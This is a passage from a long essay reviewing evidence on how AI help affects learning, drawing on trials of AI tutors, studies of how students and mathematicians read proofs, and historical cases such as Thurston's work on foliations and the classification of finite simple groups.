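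In the better controlled of their two experiments on fractions, participants first solved three easy problems alone. They then worked on 11 more, and about half of the participants had the chatbot to help them. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three final problems. Those who had used the chatbot solved 71% of these and the others solved 77%, an effect size of −0.20, almost the same as in Turkey.

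Of the people with the chatbot, 61% said they had used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems and skipped more of them than those who had asked for hints or clarifications, who solved 76%, about as many as people who had never had AI. The groups had done about equally well at the start. But people chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked for answers may have cared less about the task, especially since their pay didn't depend on getting anything right. Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget fractions, so the lower scores probably come from missed practice and less willingness to try.

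AI can also help students without doing their exercises. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (2025), 334 university students prepared for an exam from textbook material, and those who also had an AI tutor scored 0.23 standard deviations higher. Such a tutor can explain a passage that students still read themselves.

*StudentBench* (2026) directly compares AI and human tutors in preparing students for the GRE, a graduate school admissions test. It finds their results equivalent, meaning that the difference is probably smaller than a quarter of a standard deviation in either direction. The difference could still be nearly as large as the whole gain from AI in some of the trials that count as successes.

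### Four trials in ordinary classes

Trials published in 2026 followed students for weeks or years instead of single sessions. The best-known success is Google's trial in Sierra Leone of Guided Learning, a feature of its AI model Gemini. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes the trial, which included 1,763 junior secondary students in 48 mathematics classrooms. Teachers in half of the classrooms were to use Gemini in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks, about 12 hours in total. Mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations.

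Google's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* equates this with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. The gain sounds enormous in those terms because they imply that students typically improve by only about 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations in a year. According to Google, students used the tool to build conceptual understanding in over 90% of conversations, instead of just seeking answers. Google was testing its own product, but it registered the trial in advance.

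AI seems to have added much less in Tennessee. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied remedial mathematics sessions in 18 middle schools over two years. Students in randomly chosen grades practised on the learning site Khan Academy, where they could use its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which asked guiding questions and withheld answers. They gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations more per school year than students in the other grades, many of whom used practice software without an AI tutor. Earlier research had found similar gains per hour from Khan Academy without AI, so Khanmigo may have contributed nothing.

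Most students rarely asked Khanmigo for help. Although 96% sent it at least one message, the median student consulted it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. About 39% of the messages were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, and 24% were clicks on suggested prompts. Only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Some students asked for jokes or raps, and one who had already got a question wrong told Khanmigo to just give the answer, saying there was no point in doing it again.

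In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan prefers to focus on the estimated gain of 0.14 standard deviations for students who took part for a full year. He founded Khan Academy, but his choice is reasonable because many students in the trial left the remedial sessions as their scores improved. However, the figure measures the effect of the whole programme, including about half an hour of weekly practice, so it doesn't show that the AI helped.

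AI tutoring seems to have done harm at one university. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) cite a randomized trial, Jing Liu and colleagues' *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (2026), as one of the major studies with negative results.

Li and colleagues found the opposite in their own trial of 7,200 students. They let instructors design AI tools for their own courses, mostly in applied subjects such as statistics and optimization. The instructors built practice tutors, coaches that asked Socratic questions, and role-plays in which students interviewed simulated managers. The researchers then randomly assigned classes to use the tools immediately or wait a term. Compared with the same courses in earlier years, classes with the tools improved by 0.26 standard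 deviations more than the others, mostly on supervised written exams.

Li and colleagues found a gain of 0.32 when they analysed individual students. That analysis left out students in the AI classes who didn't agree to share their scores, and those students may have done worse. The class-level figure of 0.26 is safer because it includes everyone.

### Why the results differ

Li and colleagues argue that earlier trials failed because researchers imposed one tool on everyone, while instructors know what their own students need. This may explain some of their success, but it can't explain all of it, because Google supplied a single tool in Sierra Leone and saw a similar gain.

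Who decides when students use the AI probably matters more. In Turkey, students could ask the plain chatbot for a solution at any time, and most did. In Tennessee, students had to do the practice but asking for help was optional, so those who needed a tutor mostly ignored it. In Sierra Leone, teachers made the AI part of the lesson. Most instructors in Li and colleagues' trial required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before they got an answer, which resembles productive failure on a small scale.

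Two smaller trials support this explanation. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes one in five British secondary schools, where a mathematics site opened a chat when a student's answer revealed a misconception, so students didn't have to decide to ask for help. In some sessions, a human tutor checked messages drafted by Google's LearnLM before sending them. According to Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes*, students who had interacted with LearnLM succeeded on 66% of later, harder topics, compared with 61% for those with human tutors alone and 56% for those with fixed hints.

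The other trial, *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026), tested practice in which students aimed for three correct answers in a row. This practice alone did not improve learning on a later test. The results were most promising when the routine included AI help, but the gains were only marginally significant and mostly limited to material the students had practised.

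In January 2026, Khan Academy made Khanmigo easier to find by setting it to open automatically during exercises, but Oreopoulos and Low detected no change in how often students wrote to it. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology is ready for a keen student who wants to use it as a good tutor, but "most students don't use it that way".

Withholding answers seems to prevent harm but not to guarantee a benefit. Neither the chatbot with hints in Turkey nor Khanmigo in Tennessee did students' work for them. The chatbot with hints left exam scores unchanged, and Khanmigo was part of a programme that worked about as well as ordinary practice software.

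The trials also compared AI with different alternatives. In the Turkish trial, students without AI had no devices during practice. University students can open a chatbot at home whether or not their course provides one, so Li and colleagues measured the effect of adding an official tool to whatever AI students already used. In Tennessee, the comparison group had small remedial classes and often other software. Earlier practice software helped most where it replaced especially weak teaching. This may partly explain the larger gain in Sierra Leone, where students typically make slow progress.

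The tests differed too. The Turkish exam came right after practice and used very similar problems, so it could detect a small difference in what students had just learned, but it couldn't show whether the difference lasted. The Tennessee students took a general mathematics test each term, and a few hours of practice can make only a modest difference to scores on such a test.

The successful trials' results may also be closer to Tennessee's than their averages suggest. Li and colleagues' 95% confidence interval for whole classes runs from 0.02 to 0.51. Google's result has a p-value of 0.029, which implies an interval of about 0.03 to 0.49. Both intervals include 0.08, the higher of the annual estimates from Tennessee. So the AI tools in the successful trials may have helped either by about a quarter of a standard deviation or by little more than Khan Academy did.

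Few rigorous studies have followed students for long periods and in many subjects. Li and colleagues point out that many earlier studies covered a single course, lasted hours or weeks, did not assign students at random, or tested them while they could still use AI.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a gap that even good trials leave. Experiments can measure whether people acquire a skill, but only on a small scale. Usage records from AI companies cover far more people but don't show what those people can do without AI. Neither can yet show how much students in general are learning.

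### Programmers learning a new library

The closest evidence on skilled adults comes from programming. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to learn Trio, a library for writing Python programs that do several things at once. None had used it before, but all knew Python, and more than half had coded for at least seven years. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

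InfoQ (2026) reports that the programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%. The effect size was −0.74, far larger than in the Turkish trial. The AI didn't save them a significant amount of time, partly because some spent several minutes writing questions to it. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them what to look for. They also scored higher on average at every level of experience, although the groups were too small to show whether experience reduced the gap.

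The researchers watched screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant. Four participants who had it write the code and pasted in the result averaged 39% on the quiz. Another four, who repeatedly asked it to find or check for errors, averaged 24% and took the longest. Seven who asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, nearly as much as the group without AI.

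Two people let the AI write the code and then asked it questions until they understood the result, and they averaged 86%. Their approach is the most like that of a mathematician trying to learn from a finished AI proof. Two people are far too few to show that it works, and they may have been unusually curious or able to begin with. But they scored well, so receiving the solution first doesn't always prevent someone from understanding it.

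None of these trials tested mathematics graduates or research mathematicians. Like them, the programmers had to use what they already knew to learn an unfamiliar method, but they had little reason to learn it well because they earned a flat fee and were told to finish as fast as possible. A number theorist studying the Riemann proof can take months and usually wants to know why it works. But she may also have a paper to finish, and the AI will be available the whole time. In an early pilot of the programming study, about a quarter of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, despite explicit warnings.

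## Experiments on reading proofs

Most trials of AI tutors test whether students can solve problems, but someone who wants to learn from an AI's proof has to read it. Lecturers and textbooks present much of mathematics as finished proofs, so mathematics students get plenty of practice reading them, yet many do it badly. In *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension*, Hodds, Alcock and Inglis describe earlier research in which students rarely spent more than two minutes judging an argument, and some accepted one even after finding a logical flaw in it.

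Researchers have since measured how people read proofs and tried several ways of helping them. Much of this work comes from one group at Loughborough University in England, and most of it uses proofs of about ten lines.

### Questions that test understanding

In *An assessment model for proof comprehension in undergraduate mathematics*, Mejia-Ramos, Fuller and colleagues (2012) distinguish seven kinds of understanding. Three concern the details of a proof: what its terms mean, why each claim follows and how its lines depend on one another. The other four concern the proof as a whole: its main idea, what its parts are for, how its method can be used elsewhere and how it works in a particular example. The list has much in common with the abilities Avigad counts as understanding.

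One of the proofs used in this research shows that infinitely many primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. Call such numbers triadic, and call numbers that leave remainder 1 monadic. The product of two monadic numbers is

(4j + 1)(4k + 1) = 4(4jk + j + k) + 1,

so it is monadic too, and so is the product of any number of them. Now suppose there were only finitely many triadic primes, 3, p₂, p₃, …, pₙ, and let

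M = 4p₂p₃…pₙ + 3.

None of p₂, …, pₙ divides M, because dividing by any of them leaves remainder 3. The prime 3 doesn't divide M either, because it doesn't divide 4p₂p₃…pₙ. M is odd, so 2 doesn't divide it. All the prime factors of M must therefore be monadic, so M is monadic. But M is triadic by construction, and this contradiction proves the theorem.

Hodds and colleagues wrote a 14-question test on this proof, with two questions of each kind. The table gives seven of them in shortened form, with answers.

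| Kind of understanding | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | What is a triadic number? | One that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4 |
| Reasons | Why can't 3 divide M if it doesn't divide 4p₂…pₙ? | It would also have to divide M − 3, which is 4p₂…pₙ |
| Dependence | Does the claim that no triadic prime divides M depend on the result about products? | No, it follows from how M is built |
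| Main idea | How does the proof conclude that M is monadic? | All its prime factors are monadic, and so is any product of them |
| Method | What should M be in a proof about primes of the form 6k + 5? | 6p₂…pₙ + 5, leaving 5 out of the product |
| Example | What would M be if 3, 7, 11 and 19 were the only triadic primes? | 4 × 7 × 11 × 19 + 3 = 5,855 |
| Parts | Why does the proof include the result about products? | To get from the prime factors of M to M itself |

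The example also illustrates the proof, because 5,855 is 5 × 1,171, and 1,171 is a triadic prime that is not on the list.

A harder question is why the same method can't prove that there are infinitely many monadic primes. The product of two triadic numbers is monadic, as in 3 × 7 = 21, so a monadic M might have only triadic prime factors, and there would be no contradiction. A student who understands this can predict where the method fails.

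### Where students and mathematicians look

When people read, their eyes rest on one spot for a fraction of a second and then jump to another. These rests are called fixations, and longer ones usually mean that the reader is thinking harder. In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock recorded the eye movements of 18 first-year mathematics students and 12 research mathematicians as they judged whether six short arguments were valid.

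The two groups took about the same time overall, but students looked at formulae for 55% of it and mathematicians for 45%. Mathematicians also moved their eyes from one line to another about 79 times per argument, compared with 53 for students, and most of the extra movements were between neighbouring lines.

One nine-line argument relied on the claim that every number leaving remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 1. This is false for 9, whose only prime factor is 3. All the mathematicians rejected the argument, but only 55% of the students did.

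Inglis and Alcock counted how often readers of this argument looked at a line, went back to the one before and then returned. They took this as a sign that the reader was looking for an unstated reason connecting the two lines. Mathematicians made 14.9 more of these movements where the argument needed such a reason than where it didn't, and students made 5.0 more. However, six steps needed a reason and two didn't, so the mathematicians' larger figure may partly reflect a habit of going back and forth everywhere.

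The participants were checking proofs rather than trying to learn from them, but this may not matter much. Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018), in *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, recorded people reading for each purpose and found negligible differences.

Experts also disagreed about how much an author may leave out. Six of the 12 mathematicians accepted one argument about exponentials and logarithms, and six rejected it. One objected that the author's definitions weren't clear. A proof that is detailed enough for one expert may therefore leave gaps for another.

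### What mathematicians look for

For *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011) interviewed nine successful mathematicians at an American research university. All nine said they read published proofs for ideas they could use in their own work. One recalled that somebody had noticed that a particular differential equation could solve an approximation problem, and that this idea then made many related problems accessible. Another said that proofs often contain techniques that could have been stated as separate theorems but weren't, so only a careful reader finds them.

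Checking correctness mattered less to the nine interviewees. Six said they sometimes did it, but two said they generally trusted published proofs. A follow-up survey of 118 mathematicians, also titled *Why and how mathematicians read proofs* (2014), produced largely similar results to the interviews.

Formal verification can therefore relieve mathematicians of the part of reading they care about less. They will still have to read proofs for ideas, because they can't find a useful technique by reading only the theorem's statement. One of the nine said that failing to follow a proof would leave them "psychologically disabled" from using the result, even if someone they greatly respected believed it. Some mathematicians evidently feel differently, since they used the quasi-Riemann theorem without examining its proof.

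It is less clear how mathematicians read. In the survey, 92% agreed that they often skim a proof for its main ideas before reading it line by line. Inglis and Alcock tested this in *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics* (2018) by asking ten mathematicians to choose a research paper they had been planning to read. The papers were 4 to 53 pages long, and participants spent 17 to 65 minutes reading. None skimmed, which the researchers defined as reaching the last third of the paper within the first third of the reading time.

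Five participants read more or less straight through, and three did so and then returned to certain sections. One didn't understand the introduction and made little progress beyond the first few pages, although he had chosen the paper himself.

Mathematicians may be wrong about their own habits, or they may use "skim" to mean something slower. Inglis and Alcock suggest that an hour's reading might count as a skim if a mathematician would normally return to the paper later. They had also told participants to read as if preparing to write a short review, which may have encouraged them to cover everything. In *Skimming* (2013), Inglis and Alcock had already replied to Weber and Mejia-Ramos, who thought the earlier recordings did show frequent skimming.

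Greiffenhagen, in *Social Studies of Science*, describes researchers who read differently, looking for key passages that might help with their own problems instead of starting at the beginning. That may be the only practical way to read an AI proof hundreds of pages long, but the reader has to be able to tell which passages are important.

### Training students to explain each line

Mathematicians seem to look for unstated reasons more than students do, so Hodds and colleagues tried teaching students to look for them. They used self-explanation, which had already helped students study worked examples. In training that took less than 20 minutes on average, they told students to ask, after each line, why it was true, why the author had used that idea and how it connected with the rest of the proof.

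The training contrasted explaining with two easier habits, paraphrasing and monitoring. Its example was a proof that 3.14 is rational, meaning that it can be written as a fraction p/q of whole numbers. The proof takes p = 314 and q = 100. A student who says that p and q have to be whole numbers is paraphrasing, and one who says "OK, I understand" is monitoring their own understanding. A student who says that p/q equals 3.14, and that 628 and 200 would also have worked, has explained the choice.

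In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 76 mathematics undergraduates either to receive this training or to read a passage on the history of right-angled triangles. All of them then studied the proof about triadic primes, commented aloud on each line and took the 14-question test with the proof still in front of them. Trained students gave about twice as many real explanations as untrained students, an average of 11.5 against 5.8. They also averaged 18.2 out of 28 on the test, against 14.2 for the untrained students, an effect size of 0.95. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained student did better than about 83% of the untrained ones.

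The researchers adjusted for study time, so the trained students didn't do better merely by taking longer. Experience doesn't explain the difference either, because by chance the trained group included 16 first-years and the other group only 10, which should have lowered the trained group's score slightly. There was no sign that the training helped first-years more than third-years, so even students who had spent years on proofs had room to improve.

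The second experiment tracked the eye movements of 28 students as they read silently. Fixations averaged 301 milliseconds for students who had received the training and 276 for those who had read about triangles. The trained students also moved between lines more often, as the mathematicians had done, and scored 7.6 out of 10 on the test, compared with 5.6 for the other group.

In the third experiment, 107 first-years worked through a booklet for 15 minutes in an ordinary lecture. Those whose booklet taught self-explanation did better on a proof they read immediately afterwards (effect size 0.41) and on a different proof 20 days later (0.35). These are more realistic estimates of what a lecturer could expect from handing out a booklet than 0.95 is. The later test also required students to understand a new proof, which is more impressive than remembering an explanation for 20 days.

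Hodds and colleagues don't know whether the students changed how they studied between the two lectures, or whether the training would help with longer texts. A student can explain every line of a ten-line proof to herself in 15 minutes, but nobody could do that with 76,000 lines of Lean. A reader of the Riemann proof therefore needs a way to choose which steps to explain.

### Adding explanations to a proof

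Alcock had earlier tried to improve how proofs were presented rather than how students read them. Her e-Proofs showed a proof on a screen, greyed out the lines not under discussion and linked related parts with boxes and arrows. Students could also replay a recorded explanation of each step. They liked e-Proofs, and many said the recordings helped them see how individual lines fitted into the whole proof.

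Roy, Alcock and Inglis then compared an e-Proof with the same proof on paper. They randomly assigned 49 students in a real analysis course to one of the two versions and gave them 15 minutes to study it. The two groups did about equally well on an 18-point test straight afterwards. When they took the test again two weeks later, the average score had fallen by 2.8 points among students who had used the e-Proof and by only 1.3 among those who had read the proof on paper.

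This is evidence that the e-Proof group forgot more, but not that they ended up knowing much less. The two groups had almost the same average over the two tests, so the e-Proof group must have started slightly ahead and finished slightly behind, by less than a point each time. The trial used only one proof.

A second experiment suggested a reason for the forgetting. The researchers tracked the eyes of 34 students reading ordinary proofs and e-Proofs. Fixations averaged about 301 milliseconds on ordinary proofs, 300 on e-Proofs while the recording played, and 287 on e-Proofs without the recording. The shorter fixations suggest that students worked less hard on the text when they knew an explanation was available. Everyone read the ordinary proofs first, though, so tiredness may have contributed.

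Rearranging a proof hasn't worked much better. A structured proof presents the main ideas at the top and the details on lower levels. Fuller, Weber and colleagues (2014) tested such proofs. According to Hodds and colleagues' summary of an earlier version of that study, students who read them summarized the key ideas better but did slightly worse on other questions, though the latter difference could be due to chance. The layout separates some claims from the reasons for them, so readers may miss part of the argument even if they grasp the outline.

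### Natural friction

Tao uses "natural friction" to mean the signs of difficulty that human authors leave in a proof and that AI prose can remove. He distinguishes it from typos and awkward phrasing, which serve no purpose. To illustrate the value of difficult writing, he shows a page from a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain that he covered in frustrated notes when he was young. By struggling through such papers, he came to understand how Bourgain thought, and he eventually looked forward to reading them.

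Tao's story doesn't show that friction helps most readers, because he is exceptionally able and other people may have given up on the same papers. It also mixes two ways a text can be hard. Natural friction draws readers' attention to the hard steps, while missing steps force them to work things out for themselves.

Tao is right that AI proofs often hide their hard steps, as the referees for First Proof also found. It is less clear from the experiments whether readers need authors to point those steps out. In the eye-tracking study of e-Proofs, readers of the ordinary and annotated versions generally spent longest on the same lines, so students didn't need arrows to find the lines that took the most time. But some lines take longer because they contain more, and someone reading ten lines can read them all closely. In a 166-page proof, a reader who doesn't know which steps are hard could spend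 weeks on routine calculations.

Mejia-Ramos and colleagues report that mathematicians mentioned two kinds of comprehension that are not among the model's seven: recognizing where a proof becomes difficult and recognizing why the obvious approach fails. A reader could therefore do well on tests based on the model without knowing which step was hard.

The results on e-Proofs support part of Tao's argument, because they suggest that a proof can become easier to follow and also easier to forget. They complicate another part, because e-Proofs highlighted and explained the important steps instead of hiding them. Marking the difficult steps therefore isn't enough if the explanation leaves the reader little to work out. Self-explanation training made readers work harder without changing the text. It may also protect them from being misled by smooth, confident prose, because a student who tries to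 explain every line will notice when she can't.

The most direct test of Tao's claim would be to give people the same argument with and without its author's signs of difficulty, but none of these experiments did that.

### Asking an AI about a proof

Unlike a printed proof, an AI can answer a student's questions. Moradifam (2026), in *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI*, points out that a student can ask for another example, a simpler starting point or a hint, and may ask an AI things she would be embarrassed to ask in class. He thinks the benefit could be greatest in advanced mathematics, where help used to depend on the right mentor or a strong department.

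Suppose a reader of the proof about triadic primes can't see why the product in M leaves out 3. An AI could tell her to try it with 3, 7 and 11. Including 3 gives 4 × 3 × 7 × 11 + 3 = 927, which is divisible by 3. The proof would then fail, because it requires that no triadic prime on the list divides M. This is a good explanation and might keep her from abandoning the proof, but she might have worked it out herself in a few minutes.

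Moradifam warns that students can mistake an AI's fluent explanation for their own understanding. He offers arguments rather than data, but the experiments on e-Proofs give his warning some support, since students liked the recordings and remembered less. Unlike a recording, an AI can respond to a reader's particular confusion. The university students who had an AI tutor while preparing from a textbook learned more, and they kept reading the textbook themselves. It therefore seems sensible for readers to try to explain a line first and ask the AI only when they get stuck, as in the experiments that hid each answer until the student had responded.

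AI can also rewrite a proof for a particular reader, adding missing steps for a student or removing routine ones for a specialist. Each expert can then get the amount of detail they need, which no single published version can provide. But Lean's check of the original proof doesn't cover the rewritten version.

People can also turn a formal proof into an ordinary one. Early in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's Aristotle system produced a proof in Lean code that settled problem 728 in an online collection of Paul Erdős's problems. Moradifam reports that Sothanaphan then translated it into a conventional mathematical argument. Such a translation gives people a proof they can read, but they still have to work to understand it.

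An AI could help with that work by asking questions instead of answering them. The University of Warwick's *SE-Coach* uses AI to question readers about each statement in a proof and to tell them which of their explanations are good. Warwick cites the gains that Hodds and colleagues found, but the students in their experiments used slides or a paper booklet and got no feedback. Researchers would have to compare *SE-Coach* with the booklet to find out what the AI adds.

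## Earlier times when mathematicians received answers faster than they could absorb them

Experiments on reading proofs follow individual students for a few weeks at most, while historical cases cover much longer periods. Several times before AI, mathematicians received results faster than they could absorb them, and the careers of the relevant experts show some of the consequences.

### How Thurston emptied a field

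A foliation fills a space with layers, like the pages of a closed book. On a surface, the layers are curves. Parallel circles can cover a doughnut this way, but on a sphere every such pattern fails somewhere, as lines of longitude do where they meet at the poles.

The Euler characteristic detects the difference. It is the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces when a surface is divided into polygons. A cube, which counts as a sphere here, gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, and a doughnut always gives 0. A closed surface can have a foliation only if this number is 0. In 1976 Thurston proved that, in every dimension, a closed space has a foliation with layers one dimension lower than itself exactly when its Euler characteristic is 0.

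Thurston published his first paper on foliations in 1972 and three papers of breakthrough results two years later, according to *A glimpse into Thurston's work* (2020). He recalled in his 1994 essay that he could prove theorems faster than he could write them up. Within a couple of years, people started leaving the field. Mathematicians advised one another not to go into foliations because Thurston was "cleaning it out", and some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the subject. Graduate students stopped choosing it, and he soon moved on too.

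Thurston thought the subject still had open problems. *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019) points out that he called for more work in the introduction to the 1976 paper that supposedly killed the field. He hoped others would use the geometrical methods of earlier researchers, because his own method produced foliations that were hard to picture. Later work supports his view. Sergei Novikov had shown in 1965 that foliations of certain three-dimensional spaces must contain a layer of finite extent. Decades later, Gaël Meigniez proved that this does not generalize to higher dimensions by building foliations in which every layer passes arbitrarily close to every point of the space.

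Thurston blamed two other things. His papers relied on unexplained background he had picked up from colleagues, and they contained cryptic remarks, such as the claim that a certain invariant "measures the helical wobble of a foliation". Newcomers found the key proofs too hard to learn. He had also assumed that people wanted answers, but they wanted to understand the subject for themselves and get credit for their own theorems. By 1994 he believed few mathematicians understood anything close to what specialists had known in the 1970s, even though the most important theorems had been published.

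### What he did differently the next time

Thurston next studied three-dimensional spaces. He conjectured that every such space can be cut into pieces that each have one of a few standard geometries, and he proved this for a large class of spaces. This time he spent most of his effort teaching the background. He sent notes from his graduate course to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people, and seminars around the world worked through them, sometimes spending three weeks on the details of one section.

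William Thurston presented his proof of the geometrization theorem for Haken manifolds at a workshop in 1980. He found that he could explain some parts to topologists in two minutes but would need an hour for analysts, and that the reverse was true of other parts. There were also parts that nobody there could have understood within an hour, because they did not yet have the concepts.

Thurston says he also held back, and was slow to publish theorems he knew how to prove. This left room for others to earn credit. Some of them found new proofs of his main result, and the field flourished. Grigori Perelman proved the full conjecture in 2002 and 2003 using a very different method. Thurston had predicted that extending his own proof was unlikely to be enough.

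Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn thought this episode had done harm, because announcing a major proof without fully publishing it could block other people's work. Thurston replied that mathematicians had accepted the theorem quickly and used it with confidence. But he also reported that the papers with the substantive parts of the proof drew almost no response, and that few people worked through the hardest sections of his notes until much later. Mathematicians learned his way of thinking long before they learned his proof. Readers of the Riemann proof are in the opposite position, because they have a complete proof but no person's way of thinking to learn along with it.

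The contrast between the two fields is suggestive, but Thurston was judging his own career. He also made two changes at once, explaining more and leaving more for others to prove, so we can't tell from his experience which mattered more.

### Invariant theory after Hilbert

Invariant theory, a much older field, is also said to have died out because of an answer. It studies quantities that stay the same when one changes the variables in a polynomial. For ax² + bxy + cy², one such quantity is b² − 4ac. For example, x² + 3xy + y² gives 9 − 4 = 5. Replacing x with x + y produces x² + 5xy + 5y², which gives 25 − 20 = 5.

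Nineteenth-century specialists calculated invariants of more complicated polynomials, often over many pages. In 1868 Paul Gordan proved that, for polynomials of this kind in two variables, a finite list of invariants generates all the others by addition and multiplication. His proof also gave a way to compute the list.

Between 1888 and 1890 David Hilbert proved the same for any number of variables with hardly any calculation. He first showed that any infinite collection of polynomials contains finitely many, f₁, …, fₖ, such that every other member has the form A₁f₁ + … + Aₖfₖ, where the A's are polynomials. This gives a finite list for the invariants, but the multipliers A need not be invariants themselves. Hilbert used an averaging process to replace them with invariants of lower degree than the one he started with. The same argument then applies to those. Since the degree can't keep falling,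 every invariant can be built from members of the list. The proof shows that the list exists but doesn't produce any of its entries, though in 1893 Hilbert described how one could find it in principle.

Many mathematicians later said that Hilbert had killed the subject by solving its central problem. The sociologist Charles Fisher disputed this in *The Death of a Mathematical Theory* (1966), a study of the subject's specialists. They kept working after 1890 but trained too few successors, and Fisher held that a theory dies when nobody thinks of it as their field anymore. Gordan's student Emmy Noether, for example, wrote her 1907 thesis in the old style, listing more than 300 expressions for one type of polynomial. She then turned to abstract algebra, where Hilbert's methods led, and became one of its founders.

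"Death" is too strong a word, though, because mathematicians returned to the questions. David Mumford's *Geometric Invariant Theory* appeared in 1965, a year before Fisher's article, and used ideas from Hilbert's 1893 paper to build spaces whose points represent geometric objects such as curves. Computers later made it practical to find many of the lists that Hilbert had only proved to exist. The subject revived, but the people skilled in the old calculations did not get their careers back, and those who later wanted their techniques had to recover them from the literature.

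### A proof that depended on its authors

Specialists in finite groups noticed a similar danger while they could still address it. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite groups break down into simple groups, roughly as whole numbers break down into primes. The classification theorem states that every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, the largest of which has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

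Remmert and Waldecker's *Big mathematics* recounts that more than 100 mathematicians wrote the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which fills 10,000 to 15,000 pages across about 500 articles. In 1972 Daniel Gorenstein presented a plan for dividing the remaining work into cases. Colleagues thought the plan was good but completely unrealistic, yet in 1976 one of them, Jon Alperin, wrote to another of a feeling "that the ball game is over".

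Around 1980, experts announced that they had finished classifying the finite simple groups, but their proof had a gap in one case, the quasithin groups. A mathematician had partly worked out that case without publishing it, and completing the argument required deep new work. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith published the full argument in 2004, in two volumes totaling 1,200 pages.

By then the experts had a different worry, that once they were gone, the papers would still be in libraries but nobody would know how to fit them together. Steingart (2012), in *A Group Theory of Group Theory*, calls this threat "uninvention". Ronan writes in *The Classification* that the original arguments took years of study to follow and were sometimes so concise that even people in the field could not get through them. Steingart's explanation is that the specialists passed on their techniques mainly in person,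 so the printed proofs were a kind of shorthand for people who already knew them.

Gorenstein and Richard Lyons therefore decided to write the whole proof again in one place, and they recruited Ronald Solomon in 1982. Gorenstein died ten years later. The others published six volumes between 1994 and 2005, and then none for more than a decade. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups*, Solomon reported in 2018 that the seventh had just appeared and that he expected twelve in all. According to Ronan, the team had once hoped to finish by 2010. Solomon now hoped for 2023. Explaining the proof had already taken longer than the original classification, which Gorenstein liked to call the Thirty Years' War.

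Younger mathematicians did join, including Inna Capdeboscq, whom Solomon names as a co-author of the ninth volume. In 2011 Solomon and three colleagues published an outline of the original proof, which Scientific American described as part of an "ambitious survival plan". But it is hard to recruit many people for such work when others already have credit for proving the theorem.

In October 2026 a computer checked the original proof. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's AI agents translated it into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. They found many small mistakes in the published articles, as well as 34 notable departures from the published record that needed resolving. The most serious departure concerned a step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem.

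The 120 ways to rearrange five books on a shelf form an unbalanced group. Let t be the rearrangement that swaps the first two books. Twelve rearrangements give the same result whether done before or after t, namely those that keep the first two places separate from the last three. These 12 form a smaller group, which has a normal subgroup (a part that one can factor out) consisting of the three ways to shift the last three books in a circle. This subgroup has odd size, but the full group's only normal subgroup of odd size is the one that leaves every book in place. A group is unbalanced when, as here, the smaller group obtained from an element like t has an odd-sized normal subgroup that the whole group lacks.

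The theorem classifies the groups in which this happens. Cook's *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) explains that the theorem is true, but its 1986 proof depended on an assertion that Axiom disproved with counterexamples. Axiom proved the theorem in a different way. According to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese press report, Lyons and Solomon collaborated on the repair, which used a theory Solomon developed in 1976.

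Formal verification has removed the fear that the proof contains a fatal error in a part that nobody can check any more. But nobody will learn group theory by reading 43 million lines of code, so the reason for writing the twelve volumes remains. If the press report is right, the repair also drew on the memory of two people who had worked on the classification for half a century. They might not have been available if the project had begun twenty years later.

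### Fifty years with the four-colour theorem

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's proof depended on a computer rather than on a community's unwritten knowledge. In the 1970s, the computer needed 1,200 hours to check the cases.

People understand the strategy well, and part of it dates from 1879, when Alfred Kempe tried to prove the four colour theorem. Suppose a country has four neighbours, and everything on the map except that country is coloured. If the neighbours use only three colours, the country can take the fourth. Otherwise, suppose the neighbours are red, blue, green and yellow, in that order around the country. Some countries can be reached from the red neighbour by passing only through red and green countries. If the green neighbour is not one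 of them, swapping red and green throughout this group turns the red neighbour green and leaves red free for the country. If the green neighbour is one of them, a path of red and green countries separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one, so the same swap with blue and yellow, starting from the blue neighbour, must work.

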